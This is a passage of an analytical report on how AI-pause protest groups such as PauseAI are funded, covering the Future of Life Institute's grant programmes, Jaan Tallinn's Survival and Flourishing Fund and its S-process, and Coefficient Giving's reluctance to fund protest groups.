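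The institute justified the programme by arguing that many lawmakers understand the risks intellectually but do not believe that voters are worried, so they feel too little pressure to act, especially when technology companies are lobbying them. Polls show that the public is alarmed, but legislators can easily overlook people who are not organised. The institute also argued that it is unfair for a handful of executives, officials and think tanks to dominate the debate when AI will affect everyone.

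In its call, the institute offered no evidence that paid organising changes lawmakers' minds, and asked applicants to supply it by drawing on what earlier movements had learned. That was sensible for a new programme, but it means the institute committed up to $5 million to a theory it had not yet tested on AI.

Applicants first sent a letter with three 200-word statements, on the project, its likely impact and their track record. The institute invited some of them to submit full proposals of up to eight pages, which outside experts reviewed in confidence. It wanted timetables and measurable goals, and strongly preferred projects with professional organisers. It warned that requests for general support of existing organisations were unlikely to succeed and that it would probably turn down overly partisan projects. Overheads could take no more than 15 per cent. Projects could run for three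 years, but the institute would award only the first year's money at the start, and later payments would depend on satisfactory progress.

These conditions do little to help a group like PauseAI UK, which needed money for its core costs. Unregistered groups could apply only through a fiscal sponsor, and a charity is unlikely to sponsor a group that blockades offices.

The institute lists fourteen projects under the programme. The recipients include:

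- an effort to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI
- "Building Parent Power for AI Safety", which investigates parents' worries about children's use of AI and campaigns for new laws
- an initiative for Buddhists and another that prepares teaching materials on AI ethics for religious communities
- a summit for people in creative work
- a Sacramento project that challenges the dominance of large technology companies
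- training in grassroots organising for students and for workers in fields that AI is disrupting

PauseAI US's $200,000 grant came from this programme, so it is project funding, and the rules on progress and reporting presumably apply to it. If the institute awarded the full $5 million, the average grant was about $357,000, so PauseAI US probably received less than most other recipients.

Only one other project on the list openly aims to halt AI development. It funds an organisation's work to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to make an international moratorium on scaling up AI seem normal. Most of the rest aim to bring unions, parents and religious believers into the debate, many of whom may want rules for AI but not a pause. Even if the institute paid out the programme's full $5 million in 2025, that was less than a fifth of its grants that year.

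The institute does give general support to some organisations. Its *2025 Grants* page lists two such grants, one to CARMA, which researches the risks of advanced AI, and one to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The page covers only some of the year's grants, so it is not enough to establish whether the institute usually gives unrestricted money to research bodies and project money to campaigners.

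The institute's campaign grants are larger than some of its research grants. The Future of Life Institute (2024) announced sixteen grants, totalling $240,000, for research on using AI to solve specific problems. They averaged $15,000, less than a sixth of the smallest grant the engagement programme was likely to make.

A second programme, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, pays creators of videos, podcasts and newsletters who can explain AI's dangers to audiences that know little about them. The institute particularly wants people who already have a following and will cover the subject regularly. Examples include a series of YouTube explainers and a TikTok account with daily AI news. The institute does not state an overall budget for the scheme.

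Creators must disclose the institute's support so that viewers can take it into account. In September 2026 the institute was prioritizing content about the industry's race to replace people, incidents involving advanced AI, and the possibility of losing control of it. Creators who already cover these subjects give up little independence by taking the money, while those who doubt that AI could escape control would have trouble getting it. The institute therefore influences what audiences hear mostly by choosing which creators to fund, and doesn't need to edit their scripts.

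The institute has also paid for journalism and entertainment. One 2025 grant went to "Unmasking AI", an initiative that examines AI's threats to society and the relationship between technology companies and governments. The institute says it has no editorial control over the reporting. Another grant went to HITRECORD, which makes film and television projects. Others supported a faith-based initiative in Utah and a project on AI and family life.

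The Future of Life Institute also runs its own campaigns. The institute's *Our work* lists a national advertising campaign in the United States called "Protect What's Human", a public statement against unsafe superintelligence and a "Pro-Human AI Declaration". The institute has also held an assembly in Washington and set up a hub for lawsuits over AI, according to its newsletter. It therefore funds pause groups while competing with them for the same public's attention, with much more money than they have.

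### Rules on donors and directors

The institute refuses money from the largest technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names Anthropic and SpaceXAI as examples. Musk, the institute's most important early donor, now runs SpaceXAI. The institute also refuses money from any government.

The published rule covers companies. It does not mention gifts from individuals who own shares in AI companies or work for them, though such gifts are the most likely way for AI wealth to reach a charity. The institute may handle them under its separate conflict-of-interest policy.

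The institute's 2024 tax return lists five directors: Tegmark, Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. Aguirre, who is also the executive director, earned $474,839 that year. Tegmark took no salary from the institute but received $457,840 from related organisations. Each sum is larger than PauseAI US's projected annual budget.

Tallinn, who also funds AI safety work through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is the only donor with a formal say in the institute's decisions. He has been a director since its early years and has given it money in the past. The institute's earlier finances page said that donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". According to the current page, he makes decisions with four other directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy, and no other donor has any influence.

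The two versions also describe the board's role differently. In the earlier one, the directors and internal teams decided policy positions together, while in the current one, staff develop the positions and the board checks that they fit the institute's mission. If practice changed along with the wording, Tallinn has less influence over particular positions than before, but he still has one of five votes on the board, which supervises the staff.

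Both versions state that Buterin, the largest donor "by far", has no formal or informal role in decisions. His complaint in 2026 is better evidence for that claim than the institute's assurance.

### Buterin's break with the institute

Buterin wrote his March 2026 post to explain that his gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's current politics. He said that when he chose the institute in 2021, it had shown him a plan that covered the dangers of AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, along with "pro-peace and pro-epistemics initiatives", the latter meaning work to help people find out what is true. He complained that it had since begun "focusing on cultural and political action as a primary method".

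Buterin objected generally to large sums of money in coordinated politics. He thought such campaigns easily provoke a backlash and can, without anyone intending it, solve problems "in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* also quotes his warning that these approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy".

Buterin's main example was the institute's work on biological weapons, where he said its primary strategy was to build guardrails into AI models and DNA-making equipment so that they refuse dangerous requests. Users can get around such refusals with clever prompts, or by retraining a model that is free to download. A government that relies on refusals will therefore be tempted to ban freely available models. Buterin feared that the next step would be to help one supposedly responsible company become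 globally dominant and to stop everyone else from catching up.

Buterin's second worry about regulation was that governments restricting a dangerous technology usually exempt their own security agencies, which may be a source of the danger. He pointed to leaks from government laboratories. He prefers to fund technology that helps people defend themselves, and had recently committed about $40 million to secure hardware and related systems.

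The fear of a single dominant company does not apply well to pause groups, since a halt would bind every developer. The point about security agencies applies directly, because the international agency that PauseAI wants would have little value if it could not inspect military AI projects.

Buterin still approved of some of the institute's work. He was "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration, because it united conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and by research on preventing AI from concentrating power. The institute had already announced a $4 million programme on that subject in *New $4 million grants program!*

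The institute's accounts partly support his claim of a pivot. Its largest grant to an outside project in 2021 was $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "improved truth-finding tools", which fits the plan he remembers. It spent $209,782 on advertising and promotion that year, compared with $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, although the two categories may not match exactly. But the institute was already doing political work in 2021, when it employed a policy director and gave $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy around the EU's AI Act. The change was mostly in scale, which Buterin's gift made possible. If the coins had raised $25 million, the most he thought likely, they would have covered about a year and a half of the institute's spending at its 2024 rate.

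The institute did not immediately reply to CoinDesk's request for comment. Buterin said the institute had told him that artificial general intelligence was now much closer than in 2021 and that it had to counter AI companies' lobbying budgets. The institute gave grant applicants a similar reason in 2025. This explains the urgency, but it doesn't address Buterin's concern that a successful campaign could give too much power to governments or to one company.

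Buterin said he had raised his concerns with the institute several times before he went public. Two months after his post, the institute published its grant to PauseAI US. It may have chosen the recipient earlier, but it kept the grant even though its largest donor disliked political campaigning. His remaining means of pressure was publicity, which might discourage other donors. The institute can bear that risk, because new donors supplied less than 1 per cent of what it spent in 2024.

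The episode is good evidence that Buterin does not direct the institute, and so does not direct the pause groups through it, but his gift was too unusual to show much about donors in general. He gave everything at once and without conditions, and the institute has not needed to ask him for more. Pause groups have to ask for money again every year or two. Under the engagement programme's rules, the institute also decides each year whether a project has made enough progress to be paid again, which gives it the kind of control over its grantees that Buterin gave up over the institute.

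## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, the only donor with a vote on the Future of Life Institute's board, gives much of his own money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A changing panel of outsiders scores the applications, and software turns the scores into grants. For years the fund supported research institutes and lobbying groups, but none of its main grants went to groups campaigning for a pause in AI development. In 2026 it recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, nearly twice what that group had received from all its donors since 2023.

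### Tallinn's wealth and giving

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for about $2.6 billion. He later bought cryptocurrency and invested in AI companies, including DeepMind before Google acquired it. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. The fund's grant announcements do not list his current investments. If he kept his Anthropic shares, they are probably worth many times what he paid.

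Tallinn has also warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. His grants to pause groups go against his financial interest, because an enforced halt would probably lower the value of his Anthropic shares. A group that came to rely on him might still hesitate to single out Anthropic for criticism, and that would not show up in a list of grants.

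Tallinn tied his minimum giving to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, rather than to charities' needs. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he promised to give at least 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. In 2024 the lowest price was about $2,100, which made his minimum $42 million, and he reported giving $51 million.

Tallinn's published priorities centre on preventing extinction from AI. They have included certifying data centres, limiting the computing power used in training, and building a way to switch AI systems off worldwide. The fund's evaluators use his priorities as a guide but may support applications outside them. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for arranging inspections in which AI companies would check one another for risks such as a system escaping its test environment.

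The fund distributed about $152 million between 2019 and 2025, according to a copy of its home page in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. Tallinn supplied most of it. A few other funders, including the Future of Life Institute, have used the same process to distribute their own money. The fund and the institute, the two largest institutional backers of pause groups, have therefore shared a grantmaking system as well as a director.

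### How the S-process works

The fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and advises donors on where to give. Andrew Critch, a mathematician, designed its method with Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. They called it the S-process, where S stands for simulation. It works in the following steps:

1. A charity applies, or a project applies through a fiscal sponsor. Individuals without a sponsor cannot receive money.
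2. The organisers and the funder choose a new panel of evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders. There were twelve in 2025.
3. Each evaluator at least skims every eligible application. For the ones he assesses, he enters how much good the first dollar would do and the amount beyond which more money would do none. He can also adjust how quickly the value falls between those points.
4. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue in meetings and revise their numbers.
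5. The funder reads the notes, watches recordings of the discussions and scores the evaluators in the same way. He enters how much he values letting each person direct the first dollar, and how quickly that value falls as the person directs more.
6. The software hands out the budget in small amounts, such as $1,000. Each amount goes to the evaluator whom the funder values most at that point. That evaluator's numbers then send it to the applicant whose next dollar he values most.
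7. The funder can adjust the result, and he decides what to pay.

An evaluator cannot attract more money by doubling all his scores, because the software uses them only to rank his own options. His share of the budget depends on the funder's opinion of him. The funder makes the final decisions and may make grants that the process did not recommend, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

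### How one enthusiast can secure a grant

Suppose a funder has $80,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ada and Ben, equally. They take turns directing $20,000 at a time. Three applicants each want $40,000, and the evaluators score the value of each half:

| Applicant | Part of the request | Ada | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | First $20,000 | 10 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Research institute | Second $20,000 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
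| Training programme | First $20,000 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Training programme | Second $20,000 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Protest group | First $20,000 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Protest group | Second $20,000 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

Ada goes first and funds half of the institute's request. Ben scores the protest group at 8, the highest of his remaining options, and funds half of its request. Ada then funds the rest of the institute's request. Ben funds the rest of the protest group's, because he scores its second half at 7 and the training programme at 6.

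The institute and the protest group each receive $40,000. The training programme receives nothing, even though both evaluators like it and Ada thinks the protest group is worthless. If the funder had averaged the scores, it would have funded the institute's and the training programme's requests in full and given the protest group nothing.

The grant depends as much on the funder's trust in Ben as on Ben's enthusiasm for the protest group. The group would receive $20,000 if Ada had three turns and Ben had one, and nothing if Ben had none. A pause group therefore needs an evaluator who ranks it above his other options and a funder who gives that evaluator money to direct.

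The Survival and Flourishing Fund deliberately designed its process to generally favour applications that at least one evaluator is excited about, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Evaluators who strongly object can publicly disown a recommendation, and in 2025 they did so for two recipients, neither of which campaigns on AI. The organisers also added a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's scores, but it directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that year.

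### Speculation grants

A main round takes six to eight months, too long for a group about to run out of money. Speculation grants are quicker. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks "speculators", who can each approve grants alone, sometimes within a week. By February 2025 there were about forty speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20 million, according to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), Aaronson described an early version in which Tallinn gave him $200,000 to distribute to charities of his choice.

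A speculation grant counts towards the amount recommended in the next main round. A group that has received $50,000 and is then recommended for $120,000 gets another $70,000. If the panel recommends only $30,000, or nothing, the group keeps its $50,000.

The speculator has more to lose than the group. In the fund's example, a speculator named Alice grants $50,000 of her $200,000 budget to one institute. The next panel judges that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have if every dollar had done as much as the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides how generously to reward speculators that year. If he triples the figure, Alice gets $99,000 on top of her remaining $150,000, so she can direct $249,000. If the panel had valued the grant at zero, she would have been left with $150,000. Speculators can support a group that they expect the panel to dislike, but each such grant leaves them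 less to give later.

Pause groups have a good chance of finding a sympathetic speculator, since the public list of speculators includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Roman Yampolskiy, who all argue for halting the race to superintelligence. But a speculation grant is weak evidence that the fund as a whole approves of a group, because applicants normally need one to enter the main round. More than 95 per cent of the applications that past panels evaluated had one.

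### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, under which the funder adds money when a group raises donations from others. The applicant chooses a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. The software favours applicants who accept such a pledge, especially at low rates, because each of the funder's dollars then brings in more outside money.

One aim of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching grants is to increase recipients' "fundraising robustness and independence", according to the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The grants can push a group to find other donors, but a single large foundation can supply all the outside money. A recipient can choose to exclude a regular large donor from the match to force itself to look further.

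Money from Tallinn, or from an entity he funds, does not count toward a match from him. On a strict reading, a pause group that relies on the Future of Life Institute could not use the institute's grants to claim a match, because Tallinn has funded the institute. He gave it $347,000 in one round in 2020 alone.

In 2025 the fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), most of it conditional on outside donations. The total included $215,000 that MIRI had already received in speculation grants. The fund pledged the other $1,392,000 to match outside gifts dollar for dollar until the end of the year.

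### The 2025 round

The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, all of it from Tallinn, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. It assigned six evaluators to the Main Track, three to a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three to a Fairness Track concerned with people whom AI could leave behind. Evaluators could fund applications from any track.

Four groups that campaign or lobby for AI policy received a combined $4.53 million, about 13 per cent of the total. MIRI began as a research institute and now argues mainly for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute commissions polls and uses them to press for regulation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies in Washington, and Encode began as a youth movement for AI laws.

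| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $958,000 | $584,000 | $0 | $93,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $445,000 | $228,000 | $0 | $98,000 | $772,000 |
| Encode | $12,000 | $504,000 | $0 | $0 | $516,000 |

(The fund rounds its figures, so some rows do not add up exactly.)

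The AI Policy Institute and the Action Fund had support from two tracks. MIRI and Encode depended almost entirely on the three Freedom Track evaluators, who supplied 97 per cent or more of each grant. The simulated average allocated nothing to either. Its budget was small, so this does not prove that the average evaluator thought them worthless, but both would probably have received much less if scores had been averaged. The S-process has already done for policy campaigners what Ben did for the protest group.

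Tallinn can have a large effect on which campaigners get funded without choosing the grants himself, as the track totals show. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. That is about $4.7 million for each Freedom evaluator and $0.6 million for each Fairness evaluator, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track. Matching pledges and Tallinn's final adjustments may account for part of the gap, but it must mostly reflect whose judgement he valued.

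### Evaluators with a stake

Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of MIRI, were two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025. The fund's announcement of the round lists them both and includes no rule for evaluators whose own organisation has applied.

The fund does publish a narrower recusal rule. When an evaluator has also made speculation grants, the software excludes his scores when calculating how much those grants should add to his future budget, so that he can't reward his own grants. The rule does not cover an evaluator's employer.

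Bourgon and Soares's own scores can have brought MIRI at most $46,000, the amount that all six Main Track evaluators together sent it and less than 3 per cent of its total. This would be consistent with an unpublished rule that kept them from scoring MIRI, or with their declining to do so, but we cannot tell which from the figures alone.

Scores are also only part of the process, since evaluators persuade one another in meetings. The fund does not limit what they discuss with each other or with Tallinn outside those meetings. The three Freedom Track evaluators supplied nearly all of MIRI's money, and one of them is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check that person's connections. Soares and MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky are speculators, and the announcement does not show who approved MIRI's $215,000.

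Similar overlaps occur throughout the fund. Habryka, who helped design the S-process, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, for which the fund recommended $1,311,000 in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track evaluator, had received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn the year before. Because the AI safety field is small, a fund that wants informed evaluators will often pick people who know the applicants or work for them, which is a good reason to publish a recusal rule. It also means that fewer evaluators know the work of activist groups outside these circles.

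### Pause groups from 2024 to 2026

PauseAI US received speculation grants from the fund before the 2024 main round but nothing in the main round. The group wrote "SFF main round did us dirty!" in its Manifund appeal in late 2024. The fund's general list of grants does not show the speculation grant amounts because it leaves out speculation grants that were not followed by a main recommendation.

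PauseAI Global was applying to the fund at about the same time, and it is also missing from the 2024 list. Groups that try to influence policy in other ways received grants that year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $1,621,000 in the main round and another $1 million through a separate committee. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, received $288,000. The Midas Project, which campaigns against the conduct of AI companies, received $31,000.

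No pause group appears in the published 2025 recommendations either. Later that year the fund published a second list for other donors, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which shows where another $5 million or $15 million would have gone, based on the same evaluators' scores. It does not name a pause group, although most rows give only the receiving charity, and some of those charities hold funds for other projects. Stichting PauseAI, the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global, is not listed as a receiving charity.

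The 2026 main round was much larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. For the first time its list includes groups named for a pause:

| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | $480,000 | $1,497,000 |
| PauseAI Deutschland | $38,000 | none | $38,000 |

The second donor is Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. The list names him personally and does not mention Coefficient Giving. Both grants go to Stichting PauseAI, so the Dutch foundation will hold the German chapter's money. The same round included a recommended grant of $23,000 to Humans in Control, the grassroots group that Vael Gates founded.

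PauseAI Global's grant was the tenth largest of the round, counting matching pledges. Only three recipients were due to get more money from Tallinn that they didn't have to match. The grant is for general support, unlike the Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US.

The grant makes Tallinn PauseAI Global's largest known donor, since his share alone is about twice the €422,961 that the group reported from the Future of Life Institute. The full $1,497,000 would cover the group's minimum budget of $300,000 a year for about five years if the group stopped growing. It should also remove the risk of the group closing in late 2026, provided the money arrives in time. The fund planned to pay main-round grants by the end of the year, and PauseAI Global may already have received part of the sum as a speculation grant.

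PauseAI Global has no matching pledge, so its grant gives it no incentive to find new donors. This makes its budget safer for now, but leaves it with the reliance on one person that the pledges are meant to reduce.

### Possible reasons for the change

The fund publishes the grants it recommends but not the applications it rejects, so a group missing from its list may not have applied. This is a real possibility for both pause groups in 2025 and for PauseAI US in 2026. There is better evidence that both groups applied in 2024, because PauseAI US complained about the result and PauseAI Global was known to be applying.

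The demand for a halt cannot by itself explain the earlier refusals, since MIRI received $1.6 million in 2025 while calling for one. Legal form does not explain them either, because by 2024 PauseAI Global had its foundation and PauseAI US had Manifund as its sponsor. Legal form could still rule out Stop AI, which has no known charitable status.

The size of the budget probably helped in 2026, because evaluators with more money can fund groups further down their lists. But the extra $15 million that the fund simulated for 2025 would not have reached any pause group identified on its list. PauseAI Global also received one of the largest grants in 2026, whereas a group near the bottom of every evaluator's list would have received a small one.

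Two explanations remain plausible, and both could be true. PauseAI Global may have become a stronger applicant, since by 2026 it had paid staff and many more national groups. The panel also changes between rounds, and under the S-process one new evaluator with strong views can be enough to turn no grant into a large one. However, the 2024 and 2025 panels overlapped, with Mowshowitz and Nell Watson on the Freedom Track in both years, according to the 2025 announcement and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

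A reluctance to fund protests may have counted against the groups in 2024, but there was no fixed rule against it. PauseAI Global won its grant, and it still lists protests among its activities.

If PauseAI Global wants more funding, it will have to apply again, and the panel may not include anyone like its 2026 supporters. The fund warns applicants that past support does not predict future support. MIRI, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode are not on the 2026 list of recipients.

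## Why the largest safety funders hold back from protest groups

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends several times as much on AI safety as Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute combined. It has made no publicly known grant to PauseAI Global, PauseAI US, PauseAI UK or Stop AI. Its staff have described how they choose grants in general, but none is known to have published a reason for turning down a pause group. Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, believes the funder wants Anthropic to win the race to build advanced AI.

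Public records cannot rule out a hidden grant from Coefficient Giving to a protest group. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers, counts 226 published AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million, but gives no total for unpublished ones. A hidden grant to PauseAI US is very unlikely, though, because Elmore has raised money by telling donors that Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her group. PauseAI Global publishes its donors' names.

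The clearest exception is the $480,000 that Dustin Moskovitz is due to give PauseAI Global through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of Coefficient Giving's money through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have the final say on its grants, so Moskovitz could probably have removed this one. He therefore seems willing to fund a pause group when an outside panel recommends one, although his own advisers are not known to have recommended any.

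### What Coefficient Giving funds instead

In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That grant is 83 times PauseAI US's projected annual budget. The average published AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, four times that budget.

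Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work listed six subjects: technical tools for governance, government policy, AI companies' own policies, international agreements, law, and strategic analysis. It did not list protest or public mobilisation, though it allowed exceptional ideas on other subjects. The call closed in January 2026 because staff wanted to spend more time finding gaps themselves and less time answering applications.

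Coefficient Giving does fund work to influence the public. Its December 2025 newsletter, Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, advertised a job building up the field's "strategic communications". The full advertisement, Coefficient Giving's *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications*, lists polling, coalition building, spokesperson training, and media and advertising campaigns among the projects the new grantmaker might fund, but not marches or civil disobedience. It welcomes candidates from advocacy and electoral campaigns.

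The funder has supported campaigning and public outreach in other fields. It was the earliest major funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, which campaigns for more housing and has helped to change the law in New York and California, according to Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*. It has also paid Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos, $3 million for short films and $1.7 million for later production, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*. So a general dislike of campaigning cannot explain why it has kept away from pause groups.

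The other large safety funders mostly work on different things, so they may never have considered funding protest groups. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, as interested in misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Schmidt Sciences funds academic research, some of it meant to speed up AI. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and funds AI safety work on subjects such as biosecurity and the safety of models.

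### Reasons on the record and reasons that outsiders infer

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving and posts online as lukeprog, gave the fullest account of the funder's thinking in November 2024. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), he warned that people can't tell from a refusal why the funder refused, and that most guesses he had heard were wrong. The table separates what staff have said from what others have guessed.

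| Possible reason | Evidence that it guides the funder | Would it exclude PauseAI US? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers research and training to advocacy for one policy | Muehlhauser states it | Makes a grant less likely |
| Prefers larger grants and proven organisations | Published criteria | No, on size; uncertain on record |
| Prefers local funders for some foreign policy groups | Muehlhauser states it | No; it could affect PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK |
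| Legal limits | Published criteria | No; they would affect Stop AI |
| Fears that communications will backfire | Stated about communications in general | Unknown |
| Doubts that protest works | Inferred from remarks on public argument | Unknown |
| Fears harm to its own or its grantees' reputations | Inferred; staff denied it in a related case | Unknown |
| Opposes a pause | Inferred | Unknown |

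The preference for research is the best-supported explanation. Muehlhauser wrote that his colleagues were unsure how large the risks from AI were, when the worst might arrive and how to reduce them. He said most of their funding had therefore gone to training people and producing basic knowledge, "rather than work that advocates for specific interventions". This puts groups that exist to demand a halt at a disadvantage, because a halt is a specific intervention.

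This preference never ruled out advocacy. In the same post, Muehlhauser wrote that the funder's grantees regularly propose rules that nearly all the leading AI companies oppose. The preference also seems to be weakening. Coefficient Giving's new U.S. AI Policy team, which was hiring in summer 2026, wants to build "durable cross-partisan coalitions" and expects each grantmaker to direct tens of millions of dollars a year.

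Muehlhauser has expressed some sympathy for campaigning. In a later comment on the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, he said his own reasoning had suggested since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he was less sure once he took other people's views into account. He thought people who believe this should say so loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will.

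He disagrees with the activists about how much public argument can achieve. He thinks most concrete progress, such as government safety institutes and export controls on chips, came from "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years", and that public argument might have been necessary but was a small part of the work. He was discussing books and arguments, and did not mention protest. His examples are also a poor test of protest, which had received almost no money and so could hardly have produced comparable results.

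The funder's advertisement for communications staff asks for people who can foresee how a message "might backfire". Any sensible communications department wants such people, so the phrase shows caution but not what staff think of marches. Critics of PauseAI on the Effective Altruism Forum have been blunter. One complained that calling people evil makes the whole field "look like idiots". These critics do not speak for the funder, so their objections are not evidence of its reasons.

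Coefficient Giving's published criteria would exclude some pause groups but not others. It typically prefers a first grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year, which is too large for PauseAI UK's budget but not for those of PauseAI US and PauseAI Global. Both of these groups would face a higher standard for general support. They could ask for project money instead, though projects other than research and training were less likely to succeed.

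Limited staff time may also discourage funders from supporting protest groups. If a grantmaker has to direct $20 million a year, she has on average five or six working days for a grant covering PauseAI US's $440,000 budget, and investigating a controversial group could easily take longer. This is an inference from the numbers. Muehlhauser has said that a shortage of staff delays even grant renewals for organisations the funder already likes.

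Legal limits do little to explain why the largest funders hold back from PauseAI US, because foundations can lawfully give it general support. Coefficient Giving warns that organisations without American charitable status require extra checks, so a grant to the Dutch foundation behind PauseAI Global would take more work. The law is probably enough to explain why these funders hold back from Stop AI.

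### The reputational explanation

Protest was not the reason for at least one funding refusal, although many people in the field assume that it makes a group too embarrassing to fund. Open Philanthropy declined to fund AI Safety Camp, a programme that trains new researchers, whose leaders had been involved in Stop AI protests. An outside commentator wrote that funding it would have been "political suicide". The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp replied that the protests had played no part in the decision. She thought that for such training programmes, protest by the leaders was unlikely to be a significant factor by itself. The commentator promised to correct the text.

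The reply is strong evidence about the camp but weaker evidence about pause groups, because a funder may overlook what a trainer does at weekends and still refuse to pay for the protest itself. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that "being weird is a cost", though he thinks philanthropy should often accept it. His organisation funds work on the welfare of farmed shrimp, so the fear of looking odd has not stopped it before.

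There is better evidence that Good Ventures itself limits what it funds. Muehlhauser disclosed that it had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he did not specify which kinds in that comment. He described the boundary as fuzzy, thought it might move, and rejected a critic's claim that the foundation avoided anything even slightly right of centre. His team recommended such work to other donors instead, and he believed good proposals were scarcer than the money to fund them.

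This boundary does not cover pause groups, which campaign across party lines. It shows, though, that Good Ventures can turn down a project for reasons other than how much good Coefficient Giving's staff expect it to do. A similar limit on protest could exist without the public knowing. But by 2026 Moskovitz was willing to put his name to a grant for PauseAI Global.

### Disagreement about a pause

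The evidence that Coefficient Giving's leaders oppose a pause is weak. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* reported that Berger called Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on building data centres "such a bad idea". Sanders wanted to stop construction in one country, whereas PauseAI wants an international agreement on training the most powerful models. A person could easily oppose the moratorium and support the agreement, for example because a national ban might send data centres abroad.

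The funder's general outlook still differs greatly from PauseAI's. Open Philanthropy (2025) said in its newsletter that it works both to harness AI's benefits and to reduce its risks. Muehlhauser says his colleagues admire most technological progress but make an exception for a few extremely dangerous technologies, including superhuman AI. People with this view could support a halt as a last resort and still think it is a poor main demand in 2026.

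### Elmore's explanation

Elmore told supporters in late 2024 that "Open Phil will not fund us for political reasons". About a year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that the funder had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that she now knew its staff had lied to her because they served Anthropic's interests. In the discussion below the post, she said they had given her the runaround "bc they want Anthropic to win".

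She did not repeat the reasons she was given, name the people who gave them or explain what had since changed her mind, so readers cannot check whether the reasons were nonsensical. Her two explanations also differ. A funder could have "political reasons" without being loyal to any company, for example if it worried about its standing in Washington.

In a 2024 post, Muehlhauser answered a version of her charge, though he was not replying to her. He wrote that the leading AI companies were "creating enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that grantees criticised them too rarely. A colleague then collected examples of staff and grantees criticising the companies. Muehlhauser withdrew two people from the list because they were journalists at a publication the funder had never supported.

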